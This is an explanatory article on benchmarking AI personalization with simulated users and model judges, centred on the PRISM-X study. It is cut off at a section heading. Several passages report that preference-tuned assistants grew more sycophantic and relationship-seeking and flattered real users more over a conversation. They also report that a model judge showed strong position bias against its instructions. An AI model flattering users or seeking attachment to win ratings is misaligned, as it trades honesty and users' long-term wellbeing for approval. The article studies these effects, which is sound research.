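# Simulated Users as Judges of AI Personalization

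## How a simulated user comes to judge personalization

An AI system personalizes its output when it changes it because of something the user has revealed or the system has inferred about them. An assistant built on a large language model, a program that learns to write from huge amounts of text, may answer the same question differently for a vegetarian and for a hunter. Services with hundreds of millions of users now do this, typically by adding notes about the user to the instructions the model receives before a conversation. To find out whether the notes help, researchers run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that academic work often tests personalization on language models that imitate users rather than on the users themselves. A high score then shows that one model's answers suited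 another model. Only evidence from people can show whether it also predicts their satisfaction, let alone their wellbeing.

### A dinner plan, from persona to score

Ana is an invented user who is vegetarian, writes Java for a living and likes short answers. She asks an assistant to plan her dinner.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides a personalizing assistant's work into three stages. The assistant extracts stable facts about the user from earlier conversations (one of the paper's examples is "user is a Java developer"), selects the facts relevant to the new request, and uses them to write an answer that improves on the generic one. For Ana's dinner, her diet limits the ingredients and her taste for brevity limits the length, but her knowledge of Java is irrelevant. An assistant that explained the lentil curry with Java analogies would use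 more of its information about Ana but give her a worse answer.

Letting a real user talk to the assistant and then asking what she thought is simple but slow. A fully simulated benchmark uses models instead. One model writes a synthetic persona, a description of an invented or reconstructed user, such as Ana, a 34-year-old vegetarian Java developer who is impatient with long replies. A second model receives the persona and is told to write as Ana would. This simulated user asks the assistant being tested for dinner ideas. The assistant suggests a chickpea curry, with a page of directions. The simulated Ana asks for something shorter, gets five lines and ends the conversation. A model judge then reads the persona and the transcript and, following a written scale, gives 3 points out of 4.

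In place of Ana, a model now supplies the persona, plays the user and rates the result. Each job can go wrong. The persona may omit that Ana has eaten chickpeas two nights running, because nobody thought to write it down. The simulated user may restate its diet where the real Ana would have closed the app. The judge may give high marks to a plan that fits every line of the persona but that Ana would find dull.

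Researchers can also separate the jobs, by taking the persona from a real person's records or by having people hold the conversations and leaving only the scoring to a model. When closely related models do all three jobs, the same stereotype of a vegetarian programmer may shape the persona, the lines written in its name and the judge's standard for a good answer. The results would then be consistent with each other even if they were wrong about Ana.

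### The same path in a real benchmark

*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses models for nearly all of this work. Each of its 1,500 user profiles starts from the age, gender, country and similar details of a real participant in PRISM, an earlier dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, then invented the person's tastes in up to 20 domains, from alarms to flights, and wrote a matching summary of past dealings with an assistant. For example, one published profile takes its basic details from a PRISM participant, a Canadian man aged 35 to 44 who works full-time. The model added that he likes action and science fiction, admires the director Christopher Nolan and prefers a reclining seat at an evening showing.

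The man's task might be to find a film for the weekend. A model adds a situation (city, device, time of day), and Claude 3 Sonnet then plays the user. It is instructed to open with one or two sentences that don't name specific preferences, and to keep each later turn to at most three sentences. It prints a stop word when it judges the task complete and the outcome satisfactory. Otherwise, the conversation ends after 20 turns, or 30 for tasks that span several domains.

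The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives the user's demographics, preferences and history, along with the situation and the transcript, and scores personalization from 1 to 4. An assistant earns a 2 if it uses preferences only when the user states them in the current conversation. To earn a 3, it must apply preferences from earlier interactions without prompting, and to earn a 4, it must anticipate needs. The judge also gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the assistant completed the task.

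Profiles and tasks combine into 122,133 scenarios. The experiments used the scenarios for 50 profiles, about 4,100 conversations for each assistant. The seven assistants completed between 88 and 96 percent of the single-domain tasks but averaged only 1.9 to 2.3 on personalization. In the main comparison, they were told to personalize but had no information about the user, so they could hardly score a 3. This calls for caution about Zhao, Vania and colleagues' conclusion that the scores show much room for improvement. When Claude 3 Sonnet, this time acting as the assistant, received the summary of past interactions, its average on single-domain tasks rose from 2.13 to 2.59.

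Even that gain is partly circular, since a model wrote the summary from the same preferences that the judge uses. The gain shows that the assistant can find and use relevant text, but not whether a Canadian film-goer would have enjoyed his Saturday more, because there was no real user to ask.

### Three other designs

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark with no active simulated user during the test. With models' help, they wrote 1,000 preferences and paired each with a later question whose generic answer would probably violate it. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. Ana might mention her diet and later ask what to eat in Buenos Aires. Each preference comes in three forms: stated outright, implied by choices between options, or mentioned in passing during a longer chat. The benchmark inserts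 unrelated turns from real chat logs between the preference and the question.

A model judge then runs four yes-or-no checks on the answer: whether it violates the preference, acknowledges it, makes up a different one, and is helpful. A multiple-choice version needs no judge. The developers inspected 200 of the judge's evaluations by hand and found 5 percent wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but checking an answer against a preference, such as spotting a steakhouse in a vegetarian's itinerary, is a narrower task than telling whether the user likes the answer.

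CUPID, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), assumes that a person's preferences depend on context. Its example is a researcher who wants a paper to stress classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen and computational methods when it is Dr. Park. A model wrote 252 personas, each with its own circle of people, places and objects and a preference attached to each. A single model, acting as the simulated user, then talked to an assistant, scored every reply from 1 to 10 against the hidden preference, and hinted at what was wrong until a reply scored 10. In the actual test, the assistant being tested reads eight of these conversations and a new request, and has to infer the preference and satisfy it. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the final answer from 1 to 10. Hired annotators looked for the preferences in the dialogues and rated the realism of the new requests at 4.08 out of 5, and the researchers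 revised about 9 percent of the cases.

LaMP differs from the others because real people supplied its answers. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) built seven tasks from the records of actual users: which paper a researcher cited, which tag a viewer gave a film, how many stars a shopper gave a product, and the headlines, paper titles, email subject lines and tweets that people wrote. The system receives a user's earlier items and has to produce the next one. Scoring needs no judge. Choices count as right or wrong, star ratings are scored by their distance from the true rating, and texts are scored by ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences they share with the original. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) still called LaMP the standard testbed for personalization through prompts.

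LaMP's weakness is that it would give a lower score to a headline that differs from the journalist's own, even if the journalist liked it more. Its data records what users did but not what they thought of the system's output.

| Benchmark | Source of the persona | User's side of the conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaLens | Real demographics; model-written tastes and history | A model, live during the test | Model judge, 1 to 4 |
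| PrefEval | Preferences written by researchers with models' help | Scripted, with real chats as filler | Model judge with four checks, or multiple choice |
| CUPID | Model-written | A model, recorded before the test | Model judge, 1 to 10, and match with the hidden preference |
| LaMP | Records of real users | None | Comparison with what the user wrote or chose |

### How common simulation is, and why

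In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) surveyed personalization papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. They found 43 papers with "personalization" or "personalized" in the title and kept the 31 that offered a new method or evaluation. According to their introduction, 18 of the 31 used synthetic user datasets, 17 used model judges and two ran studies with real end users. The counts differ slightly in their appendix, where 14 papers relied mainly on synthetic data and 18 used model judges, ten of which checked the judge's reliability.

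Both places agree on the two studies. One had eight users, and the other collected satisfaction ratings from 1,233 users of a service that recommends scientific papers. A single author did the labelling, and a title search misses papers that personalize under another name, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but the gap between two and 31 is too wide for these limitations to matter much. Balepur and colleagues later interviewed users of their own research assistant, who pointed out faults that the automatic scores had missed.

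Cost is a major reason for using simulated users. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) ran the same two tasks with people and with simulated users whose prompts included a detailed profile. A mathematics tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with a simulated user, while a conversation to help write a document cost $6.50 and $0.10. At those rates, playing through every PersonaLens scenario once with a single assistant would cost around $12,000 with simulated users and more than $650,000 with people. These estimates are rough because the tasks differ, but the gap explains why nobody has run all the scenarios with people.

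Simulated users also save time, since the human conversations in SimulatorArena lasted more than 20 minutes each. They make tests easier to repeat, too. A pool of human raters changes from month to month, which makes a score from March hard to compare with one from June, but Dou and colleagues could test 18 assistants with the same set of simulated users. Companies with a running product can test on real users, but, as *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) notes for recommender systems, live tests also cost money and risk giving those users a worse service.

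Privacy is the remaining obstacle. LaMP's email task, for example, draws on a private collection of messages. *PRISP* (2026) left the task out because the data were inaccessible, and *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* did the same. People are often least willing to publish the histories that would make a test of personalization realistic, but an invented user such as Ana has no private messages to protect.

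Kim and colleagues chose synthetic data for CUPID for a different reason, to control what the histories contain. The designer of an invented history decides how often a preference appears, how clearly it is stated, and whether it changes halfway through, and can make sure the answer can be found in the history. Kim and colleagues concede that such data may not fully represent how real users behave. Neither control nor low cost bears on whether the simulated judgments are right.

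### Who judges, and what they judge

A claim that a benchmark "agrees with human judgment" can mean several things, depending on whose judgment is used and when. When Ana reads the plan, she knows best what she feels like eating, but she has not yet cooked it. Some months later, she has cooked the dish or abandoned it, and her tastes or her opinion of the assistant may have changed. Her two judgments can differ without either being a mistake. Few studies return to the same people, but Kirk and colleagues did so with 530 PRISM participants two years after the original ratings.

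A third-party annotator is a person who rates an answer meant for someone else, in this case by reading Ana's profile and marking the plan on her behalf. The annotator brings human common sense but knows no more about Ana than the profile contains, and tastes vary a great deal. Dou and colleagues compared pairs of people who had worked on the same document topic with the same assistant. The two people rated the interaction differently in 78.5 percent of cases, and by more than one point out of ten in 42 percent. Some of that difference must come from the conversations, which took different courses, but one person's rating is still a poor substitute for another's.

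A model judge may apply a general rubric, as in PersonaLens, or may be instructed to judge as a particular user, such as Ana, would. Either way, it has only a written profile of the user, as an annotator would. In PersonaLens, Zhao, Vania and colleagues validated their judge against three researchers with expertise in personalization. Agreement with these researchers shows that the judge applies the rubric much as an expert does, but it doesn't show whether the rubric captures what users want.

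Judges can also rate different things. Preference is a choice between answers, such as Ana liking one dinner plan better than another. Satisfaction is a rating of a single answer or conversation, so she may be satisfied with both plans or with neither. Task success means that she ended up with a dinner she could cook from what was in the kitchen. These ratings can easily differ. An assistant can complete the task but irritate her by mentioning her job, or please her with a recipe that needs an ingredient no shop near her sells.

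A wellbeing outcome measures how a person's life is going, such as their loneliness or life satisfaction, rather than how they rate a conversation. The difference hardly matters for dinner plans, but it may matter a lot for someone who talks to an assistant every night because there is nobody else to talk to. Kirk and colleagues found that training models on people's preferences made the models more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short sessions, but the researchers warn that the long-term effects could be harmful. A judge that reads only a transcript can at best forecast wellbeing, because the transcript doesn't record how the user is doing months later.

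### Measuring agreement

When a study compares simulated judgments with human ones, the choice of measure can determine whether they appear to match well or badly.

Suppose four people each choose between dinner plans A and B. The first three choose A and the fourth chooses B, while their simulated copies choose B, A, A and A. Aggregate accuracy is the match with the average score or ranking across many people, and here it is perfect because plan A wins three to one in both groups. Individual accuracy is the match with each particular person. Only the second and third copies agree with their originals, so individual accuracy is two out of four, no better than tossing a coin. A canteen could use this simulator to choose one plan for everyone, but not to personalize the choice for each diner.

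People are not perfectly consistent, so a simulator cannot be expected to predict every individual's choices perfectly. A more realistic benchmark is the human ceiling, the rate at which people agree with themselves or with each other. If ten people face the same choice twice, a week apart, and eight repeat their answer, the ceiling is 80 percent. A simulator that matches six of the ten is 20 points below the ceiling, and its 40-point distance from perfect accuracy overstates its error. A simulator can also exceed the ceiling. If someone picks curry nine times in ten, independently each time, two of her choices will match 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a simulator that always answers "curry" will be right 90 percent of the time. Agreement between different people is a less reliable ceiling for matters of taste, since two raters may differ because one was careless or because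 they like different food.

Benchmarks mostly exist to rank systems, so many studies report a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for an identical order. If people rank four assistants 1, 2, 3, 4 and simulated users rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences in rank are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Spearman's rho is calculated from these squares. With n systems, it equals 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of systems. Five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because the two measures can give different values for the same rankings, readers need to know which one a paper uses.

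Both measures can be high by chance when the sample is small. Of the 24 possible orders of four assistants, four give a rho of 0.8 or better, so a random order would do as well one time in six. The result also depends on the level of comparison. Dou and colleagues calculate correlations over single conversations, groups of conversations and whole assistants. Averaging removes much of the noise from individual ratings, but it also removes the differences between individuals. A rank correlation is also unaffected by constant bias. If simulated users rated every assistant exactly two points higher than people do, rho would still be 1.

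Labels such as "personalized" and "not personalized" need another measure, because two raters who say yes to nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose an annotator and a model judge each label the same 100 answers and each say yes to 80. They agree on 80 answers, 70 times on yes and 10 times on no. If each had chosen its 80 yeses at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa divides their agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, a much weaker result than 80 percent agreement suggests.

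The validation of PersonaLens compared its judge with three human annotators on 100 conversations. The average kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.78 for task completion and 0.52 for personalization, the lowest for any of the six qualities compared, although personalization is what the benchmark exists to measure. The annotators agreed more with one another on personalization, with a Fleiss' kappa (a related statistic for more than two raters) of 0.75. Human agreement is not always so high. Zhang and colleagues hired three annotators to decide whether conversations justified the statements that a model had extracted about other people, and their kappa was only 0.31.

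In research on simulated users, calibration error is the gap between a system's success rate with simulated users and its rate with real ones, averaged across levels of task difficulty. Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually concerns how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose an assistant succeeds with simulated users on 90 percent of easy requests, 70 percent of medium ones and 40 percent of hard ones, and with real users on 80, 65 and 55 percent. The gaps are 10, 5 and 15 points, so the calibration error is 10 points. If each level contains equally many requests, the overall success rate is two thirds in both cases. Comparing only the overall rates would miss that the simulated users make easy requests look easier than they are and hard ones harder.

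## One experiment run with real people and with simulated copies of them

In PRISM-X, 530 people compared personalized and ordinary AI models in September 2025. A language model then repeated the comparison in the role of the participants, which gave the researchers pairs of human and simulated judgments about the same four models.

### The people and their earlier ratings

The participants came from PRISM, the dataset that also supplied the demographic details for PersonaLens. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English speakers in late 2023 through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. Participants first filled in a survey in which they gave their demographic details, described their values, and wrote in their own words how an AI model should behave.

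Participants then each held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something tied to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that earlier scores wouldn't anchor later ones. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model. Because people tend to rate long answers higher, the researchers told the models to stay within 50 words.

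This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, each linked to a participant's profile. The sample leans white, Western and educated, as do the 530 participants who returned for PRISM-X. Those 530 were born in 52 countries, but 42 percent were born in the United Kingdom or the United States.

The share of these participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3 percent in 2023 to 32.3 percent in 2025, but their preferences seem to have changed less. When the researchers showed them the instructions they had written in 2023, 92 percent agreed that the text still represented their preferences, although 47 percent edited it when they had the chance. The 92 percent figure is probably too high, because seeing one's own words may encourage agreement. Whether preferences stayed stable matters because both the personalized models and the simulated users relied on the 2023 data.

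### Four models, two of them personalized

Participants compared four assistants without knowing which was which. The generic model had no information about the user. The prompted model received notes about the user along with its instructions, much as commercial assistants do. The notes held demographic details and, for some participants, also their own instructions and GPT-4o's summary of their past choices.

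The other two assistants received further training on PRISM ratings. Pooled tuning trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on everyone's preferences together. Individual tuning trained the same model on the same ratings but also kept track of who preferred what. The method comes from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024).

Both kinds of tuning learn from pairs of answers to the same message, one the user preferred and one the user rated lower. For each answer, the training program divides the tuned model's probability of writing it by the original model's probability, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. The loss for a pair is −log σ(β × (log ratio of the preferred answer − log ratio of the other)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β, here 0.5, controls how far the model may move from the original.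 Reducing the loss makes preferred answers more likely relative to the others.

Individual tuning adds ten learned vectors, different for each user, in front of the user's message. They work like ten extra words that no person could read. In PRISM-X, each user's vectors are a weighted mixture of ten shared sets, so the vectors for someone with few ratings can draw on ratings from people with similar tastes. Half of the training loss uses the person's own vectors, and half uses a generic set meant for users who aren't in the training data.

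A tuned model may beat the generic one simply because training on people's ratings improved its answers for everybody. Only the comparison between individual and pooled tuning shows how much knowledge of the particular person adds.

### What the people preferred

Each participant went through four rounds: a subject of their choice, personal values, a controversy, and emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each round, the participant wrote an opening message, read one answer from each of the four models, and picked a favorite. They then talked with all four models side by side for two minutes. Afterward, they ranked the models, rated each from 0 to 100, and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

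| | Prompted | Generic | Pooled tuning | Individual tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite after the first answer | 17.7% | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Estimated chance of ranking first after the conversation | 17% | 22% | 30% | 31% |
| Rating, compared with the generic model | −3.61 | 0 | +4.33 | +5.78 |
| Weekly payment, compared with the generic model | −$0.22 | $0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |
| Average length of the first answer, in characters | 262 | 306 | 355 | 355 |

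Tuning clearly helped, but most of the benefit depended little on tuning to the individual. Individual tuning scored 1.46 points out of 100 above pooled tuning, a quarter of its lead over the generic model. That difference was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the rankings, where individual tuning beat pooled tuning in an estimated 51 percent of direct comparisons. The $0.10 difference in payment was borderline significant.

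The prompted model did worse than the generic one, mostly because it wrote shorter answers. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 57 percent higher odds that the participant would choose it. Adjusting for length reduced the lead over the generic model to 2.54 points for pooled tuning and 3.26 for individual tuning, a difference of about 0.7 points. The adjustment may be too large, since people also talk longer with an assistant they like, but it makes the case for individual tuning look even weaker.

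To find out what else the tuning had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, score the assistants' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. With length held constant, people's ratings were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.25 higher for sycophancy and 1.11 higher for relationship-seeking. The researchers repeated the scoring and got closely matching results, which shows that GPT-5.4 applied its scale consistently, but not that people would call the same messages sycophantic.

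A person's favorite model often depended on how preference was measured. Ratings and payment offers agreed on the top model in 72.3 percent of cases, but stated preferences agreed with behavior, such as which model a person answered first or wrote to most, in only about 30 to 39 percent. Two unrelated measures would agree about a quarter of the time by chance. So even a simulator that predicted ratings perfectly would be a poor guide to which assistant people will use.

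### The simulated version

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, simulated the participants. Its prompt contained each participant's demographic details, their description of their values and the instructions for AI they had written in 2023. The researchers ran the simulation in two main ways.

In the transcript condition (Sim-Judgement in the paper), GPT-4o read the real participant's four conversations and ranked the assistants as that participant would. This is the easier task, because the real person's messages show what they cared about that day. In the conversation condition (Sim-Dynamic), GPT-4o received only the profile and the subject of the round. It wrote its own messages to all four assistants, for as many turns as the person had taken, and then ranked the assistants. This is closer to how a fully simulated benchmark works.

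Some conversations had broken off with technical errors. After removing every round that contained one, the researchers could compare 1,855 rounds from 497 people.

To measure aggregate accuracy, the researchers fitted a Plackett–Luce model to each set of rankings. The model gives every assistant a "worth", and an assistant's chance of ranking first is its worth divided by the sum of all the worths. The human worths are 0.17, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.31, the estimated chances in the table. The same calculation works for any pair, so individual tuning should beat the generic model in 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.22), or about 58 percent of comparisons (59 percent before rounding). The researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the human and simulated worths, which, unlike a rank correlation, uses the size of the differences as well as the order.

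To measure individual accuracy, they compared the simulated user's ranking with the real person's in each round. They calculated how often the two had the same favorite, which would happen in 25 percent of rounds by chance, and averaged Kendall's tau over all rounds.

To estimate the human ceiling, the researchers turned each participant's 0-to-100 ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had just given. The favorites matched in 68.8 percent of rounds, and the average tau was 0.57. This ceiling is unusual because it compares two question formats minutes apart rather than the same question on two days. Participants could remember their rankings when they gave their ratings, which would raise the ceiling, while ties and careless slider movements would lower it. A test a week later might well give a different number, but the gap between the ceiling and the simulators'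 results is wide enough to remain after a sizable correction.

### Near-perfect agreement on four averages

In aggregate, the simulated worths closely tracked the human ones, with correlations of 0.99 in the transcript condition and 0.98 in the conversation condition. A developer could have used the simulation to answer correctly whether tuning beats prompting for these models, without recruiting anyone.

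However, the correlation is based on only four points, and two of them are nearly identical. If the human worths of the two tuned models were swapped, giving pooled tuning 0.31 and individual tuning 0.30, the new list would still correlate with the original at 0.99. The correlation therefore barely depends on which of these two models ranks higher, even though this is the only comparison that isolates individual personalization.

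The transcript condition reversed those two models and put pooled tuning first. This shouldn't count as a serious error, since the people themselves were almost evenly split. But the reversal means the 0.99 is no evidence that simulated users can tell whether personalization to the individual works.

Of the three versions, only the conversation condition, which contained none of the participant's own conversation, ranked all four models in the same order as the human participants. The third version casts doubt on how much this means. It gave GPT-4o the participant's real opening message and let it continue from there, which should have brought the simulation closer to the person. Instead, the correlation fell slightly, to 0.95, and the generic and prompted models swapped places in the ranking.

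Individual tuning looked more valuable in an earlier evaluation with simulated users than it did with real people. Li and colleagues tested their method on PRISM data with GPT-4o simulating the users, and individual tuning beat pooled tuning in more than 60 percent of comparisons. When real PRISM participants judged the same kind of model in PRISM-X, individual tuning won 51 percent.

The setups differ too much for a clean comparison. In the earlier test, both models could also read a text about the user, and GPT-4o judged single answers rather than whole conversations. GPT-4o also saw the feedback the real user wrote after the conversation and the user's ratings from other turns. A judge with this information may more reliably reward answers that match the recorded preferences than the person would. The drop from over 60 percent to 51 percent fits that explanation but does not prove it.

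### How often the copies matched the person

At the individual level, the agreement largely disappears.

| Judge | Same favorite as the participant | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulated user, participant's transcripts | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Same average ranking for everyone | about 31% | about 0.18 |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

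A tau of 0.22 means that the simulated user ordered about 61 percent of the pairs of assistants the same way as the participant. A tau of 0.11 means between 55 and 56 percent, where chance would give 50 percent. On favorites, the transcript condition was about a third of the way from chance to the human ceiling, and the conversation condition about a sixth.

Chance is also a lenient standard, because some models are better than others for nearly everybody. The fourth row of the table shows a stricter standard, derived from the published human results. It is a judge that ignores the participant and always ranks the models in the average human order (individual tuning, pooled tuning, generic, prompted). The estimated human win rates for the six pairs range from 51 to 65 percent and average 59, so this judge would put 59 percent of pairs in the participant's order, which gives a tau of about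 0.18. It would also name the participant's favorite about 31 percent of the time.

This imaginary judge has an unfair advantage, since its fixed order comes from the same people whose choices it predicts. Still, it uses no information about individual participants, and the simulated users who held their own conversations had a lower tau than it did and matched only about one more favorite per hundred rounds. Their success above chance is therefore not evidence that they captured individual participants' preferences.

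The transcript condition did better than the fixed order, especially on favorites. Some of that improvement may reflect the participant's tastes, but some may come from the transcripts themselves, because most readers would mark down an assistant that gave a vague or confused answer in a particular round, whatever their tastes. Swapping profiles between participants would separate the two explanations. If GPT-4o still identified 40 percent of the favorites with someone else's profile, the persona would have contributed nothing.

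The subject of the conversation made a difference only when GPT-4o wrote its own messages. Its tau was 0.06 when the subject was open, 0.14 for emotional wellbeing and 0.17 for personal values. This makes sense if a profile that describes someone's values helps more in predicting how they would discuss those values than in predicting what they would bring up when the subject is open.

### Agreement without knowledge of the person

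Simulated users can reproduce people's average preferences without knowing anything about a particular person if both groups reward the same features of a text. In PRISM-X they largely did. Each additional 100 characters of conversation raised an assistant's odds of being ranked first by about 15 percent, with little difference between people and simulated users. An extra point of specificity raised the odds by about a third for both groups. An extra point of sycophancy raised them by 18 percent among people and slightly more among the simulated users who held their own conversations. The main exception was relationship-seeking, which raised the odds by 12 percent among people but had no effect among those same simulated users.

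In the table of human results, the prompted model wrote the shortest first answers, followed by the generic model and then the two tuned models. These four average lengths correlate with the human worths at 0.99, so scoring the models by character count alone would match GPT-4o's best aggregate result. GPT-4o probably did more than count characters, but a preference for longer answers, shared with the human judges, could be enough to produce a correlation of 0.99 across these four models.

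This is a problem for personalizing an assistant to someone like Ana, who likes short answers. If her simulated copy preferred long answers, as most participants do, a developer who used it to choose between a brief assistant and a wordy one for her would pick the wrong one. The simulation's excellent accuracy on averages would not reveal the error.

The order of the assistants affected GPT-4o's rankings much more than the participants', although the researchers had explicitly instructed it not to let the order influence the ranking. They shuffled the assistants in every round, so each position should have taken the top rank about 25 percent of the time. Participants gave each position the top rank in 23.2 to 28.6 percent of rounds, slightly favoring the last. In the transcript condition, GPT-4o gave the top rank to the first assistant in 33.8 percent of rounds and to the last in 15.0 percent.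 In the conversation condition, the figures were 44.9 and 7.2 percent.

The averages were accurate despite this strong bias because the order of the models was shuffled. Each model was listed first about equally often, so the advantage of that position canceled out across all the rounds. Within a single round, however, the bias often overrode whatever GPT-4o might have inferred about the person. If a benchmark always listed a company's own assistant first, the same bias would make that assistant win on average too.

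### Different people, similar conversations

The conversation condition did worse than the transcript condition partly because the simulated users differed from the people they represented in what they talked about and how they talked.

The researchers grouped the opening messages by subject. Simulated users wrote most of the messages on standard policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Some subjects came up only in people's messages, including abortion, Israel and Palestine, and immigration to the United Kingdom. Developers train models like GPT-4o to be careful with such subjects, and GPT-4o rarely brings them up unprompted. People also discussed events that happened after GPT-4o's training data ended, such as the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

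GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages as well as the assistants', again from 1 to 10:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy toward the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Disclosure of personal values and experiences | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Persona parroting | 1.36 | 3.62 |

Persona parroting means restating the profile instead of talking like someone who has that background. For example, a simulated Ana might open with "As a 34-year-old vegetarian Java developer", which the real Ana would probably never say. The prompt may be part of the cause, since GPT-4o was instructed to reflect its assigned traits and to base its responses on the participant's written instructions. Repeated scores for the naturalness of simulated messages also varied more than the other scores, but not enough to explain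 a five-point gap.

The simulated users also resembled one another more than people do. The researchers converted each user's messages into a list of numbers that represents their content, then calculated the distance between every two users who had discussed the same type of subject. The distances were much smaller between simulated users than between real ones. The researchers compared the two sets of distances with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It exceeded 0.90 for all four types of subject. The loss of variety was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people differed from each other most. Using simulated users to test an assistant that gives emotional support would therefore be particularly risky.

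Work on other simulators suggests that this is not limited to GPT-4o. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found that they covered the range of human behavior poorly. Combining two simulators that behaved in complementary ways was a first step toward narrowing the gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users in customer service were too wordy and uniformly polite. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found politeness markers such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2 percent of simulated users' turns, compared with 19.9 percent of human users' turns.

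A loss of variety among simulated users harms a personalization benchmark more than a constant error does. If a thousand simulated users write much alike, an assistant can satisfy them all with one style, and adapting to each user will appear to bring little benefit even where real users would notice it.

### Flattery that feeds on itself, but only among people

The assistants changed their behavior in response to the simulated users' unnatural messages. The same models scored 0.41 points higher on sycophancy, 0.85 higher on specificity and 1.25 higher on opinionatedness (a willingness to take positions) with simulated users than with people. The simulated users were therefore judging somewhat different behavior from what the participants had seen.

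The researchers then examined how the two sides influenced each other from turn to turn. They scored each message separately in conversations with at least three user messages. They then used regressions to estimate how one side's sycophancy predicted the other side's sycophancy in its next message, controlling for the other side's previous score.

In conversations with real people, more sycophancy from either side was followed by more from the other. When the assistant's message was one point more sycophantic, the user's next message scored 0.057 points higher. When the user's message was one point more sycophantic, the assistant's reply scored 0.151 points higher. Simulated users responded to the assistant's sycophancy as people did, with the same 0.057-point increase. But when a simulated user's message was one point more sycophantic, the assistant's reply scored 0.084 points lower.

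Relationship-seeking followed a similar pattern. When real people talked with assistants, friendliness from either side predicted more friendliness from the other. Simulated users started friendly and stayed that way regardless of how the assistant responded, while the assistants gradually became less friendly.

These effects are small, and regressions on ordinary conversations cannot establish that one message caused the next. It is also unclear why the assistants became less flattering with simulated users. Simulated users may already have reached a level of flattery that people almost never reach, since 90 percent of the human conversations received the lowest possible score for user sycophancy. A developer who used these simulated users to test whether an assistant and its user make each other more flattering would see the assistant become less flattering, although the same assistant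 tended to become more flattering with real users.

### An old simulator and small assistants

PRISM-X describes its simulator as widely used but relatively naive. The simulator was GPT-4o, given a profile and told to play the part, with no further training on human conversations. Newer simulators receive such training, and some use far more detailed personas. The accuracy figures of 40.1 and 32.3 percent therefore describe one common method, and better simulators may well exceed them. But a correlation over four models would still be weak evidence with any simulator.

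The assistants were limited too. The prompted model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the researchers had not optimized its instructions. They expect prompting to work better with the strongest commercial models, so its poor result here doesn't show that the memory features of today's assistants work poorly.

The gain from individual tuning may have been small partly because the pooled ratings included those of the 530 people who later judged the result. If they returned to the same subjects in the same style, pooled tuning may already have adapted to them somewhat, leaving less for individual tuning to add. The gap might be wider among people whose preferences differ more, or with more ratings from each person.

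For anyone who still wants to use simulated users, the researchers recommend shuffling the order of the assistants, starting some conversations from current news, and adjusting the simulator until its style resembles that of real people. Shuffling takes almost no effort, but it only keeps order effects out of the averages. Adjusting the style requires a sample of real conversations, so even a simulated evaluation would need some human users first.

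## Model judges compared with human ratings of personalized answers

In PRISM-X, some of the simulated users' errors came from the conversations that GPT-4o wrote for them. Giving people and models the same finished text to judge removes that source of error. It also lets researchers see how well a human stranger judges when given the same written profile.

### What a judge can infer from a profile

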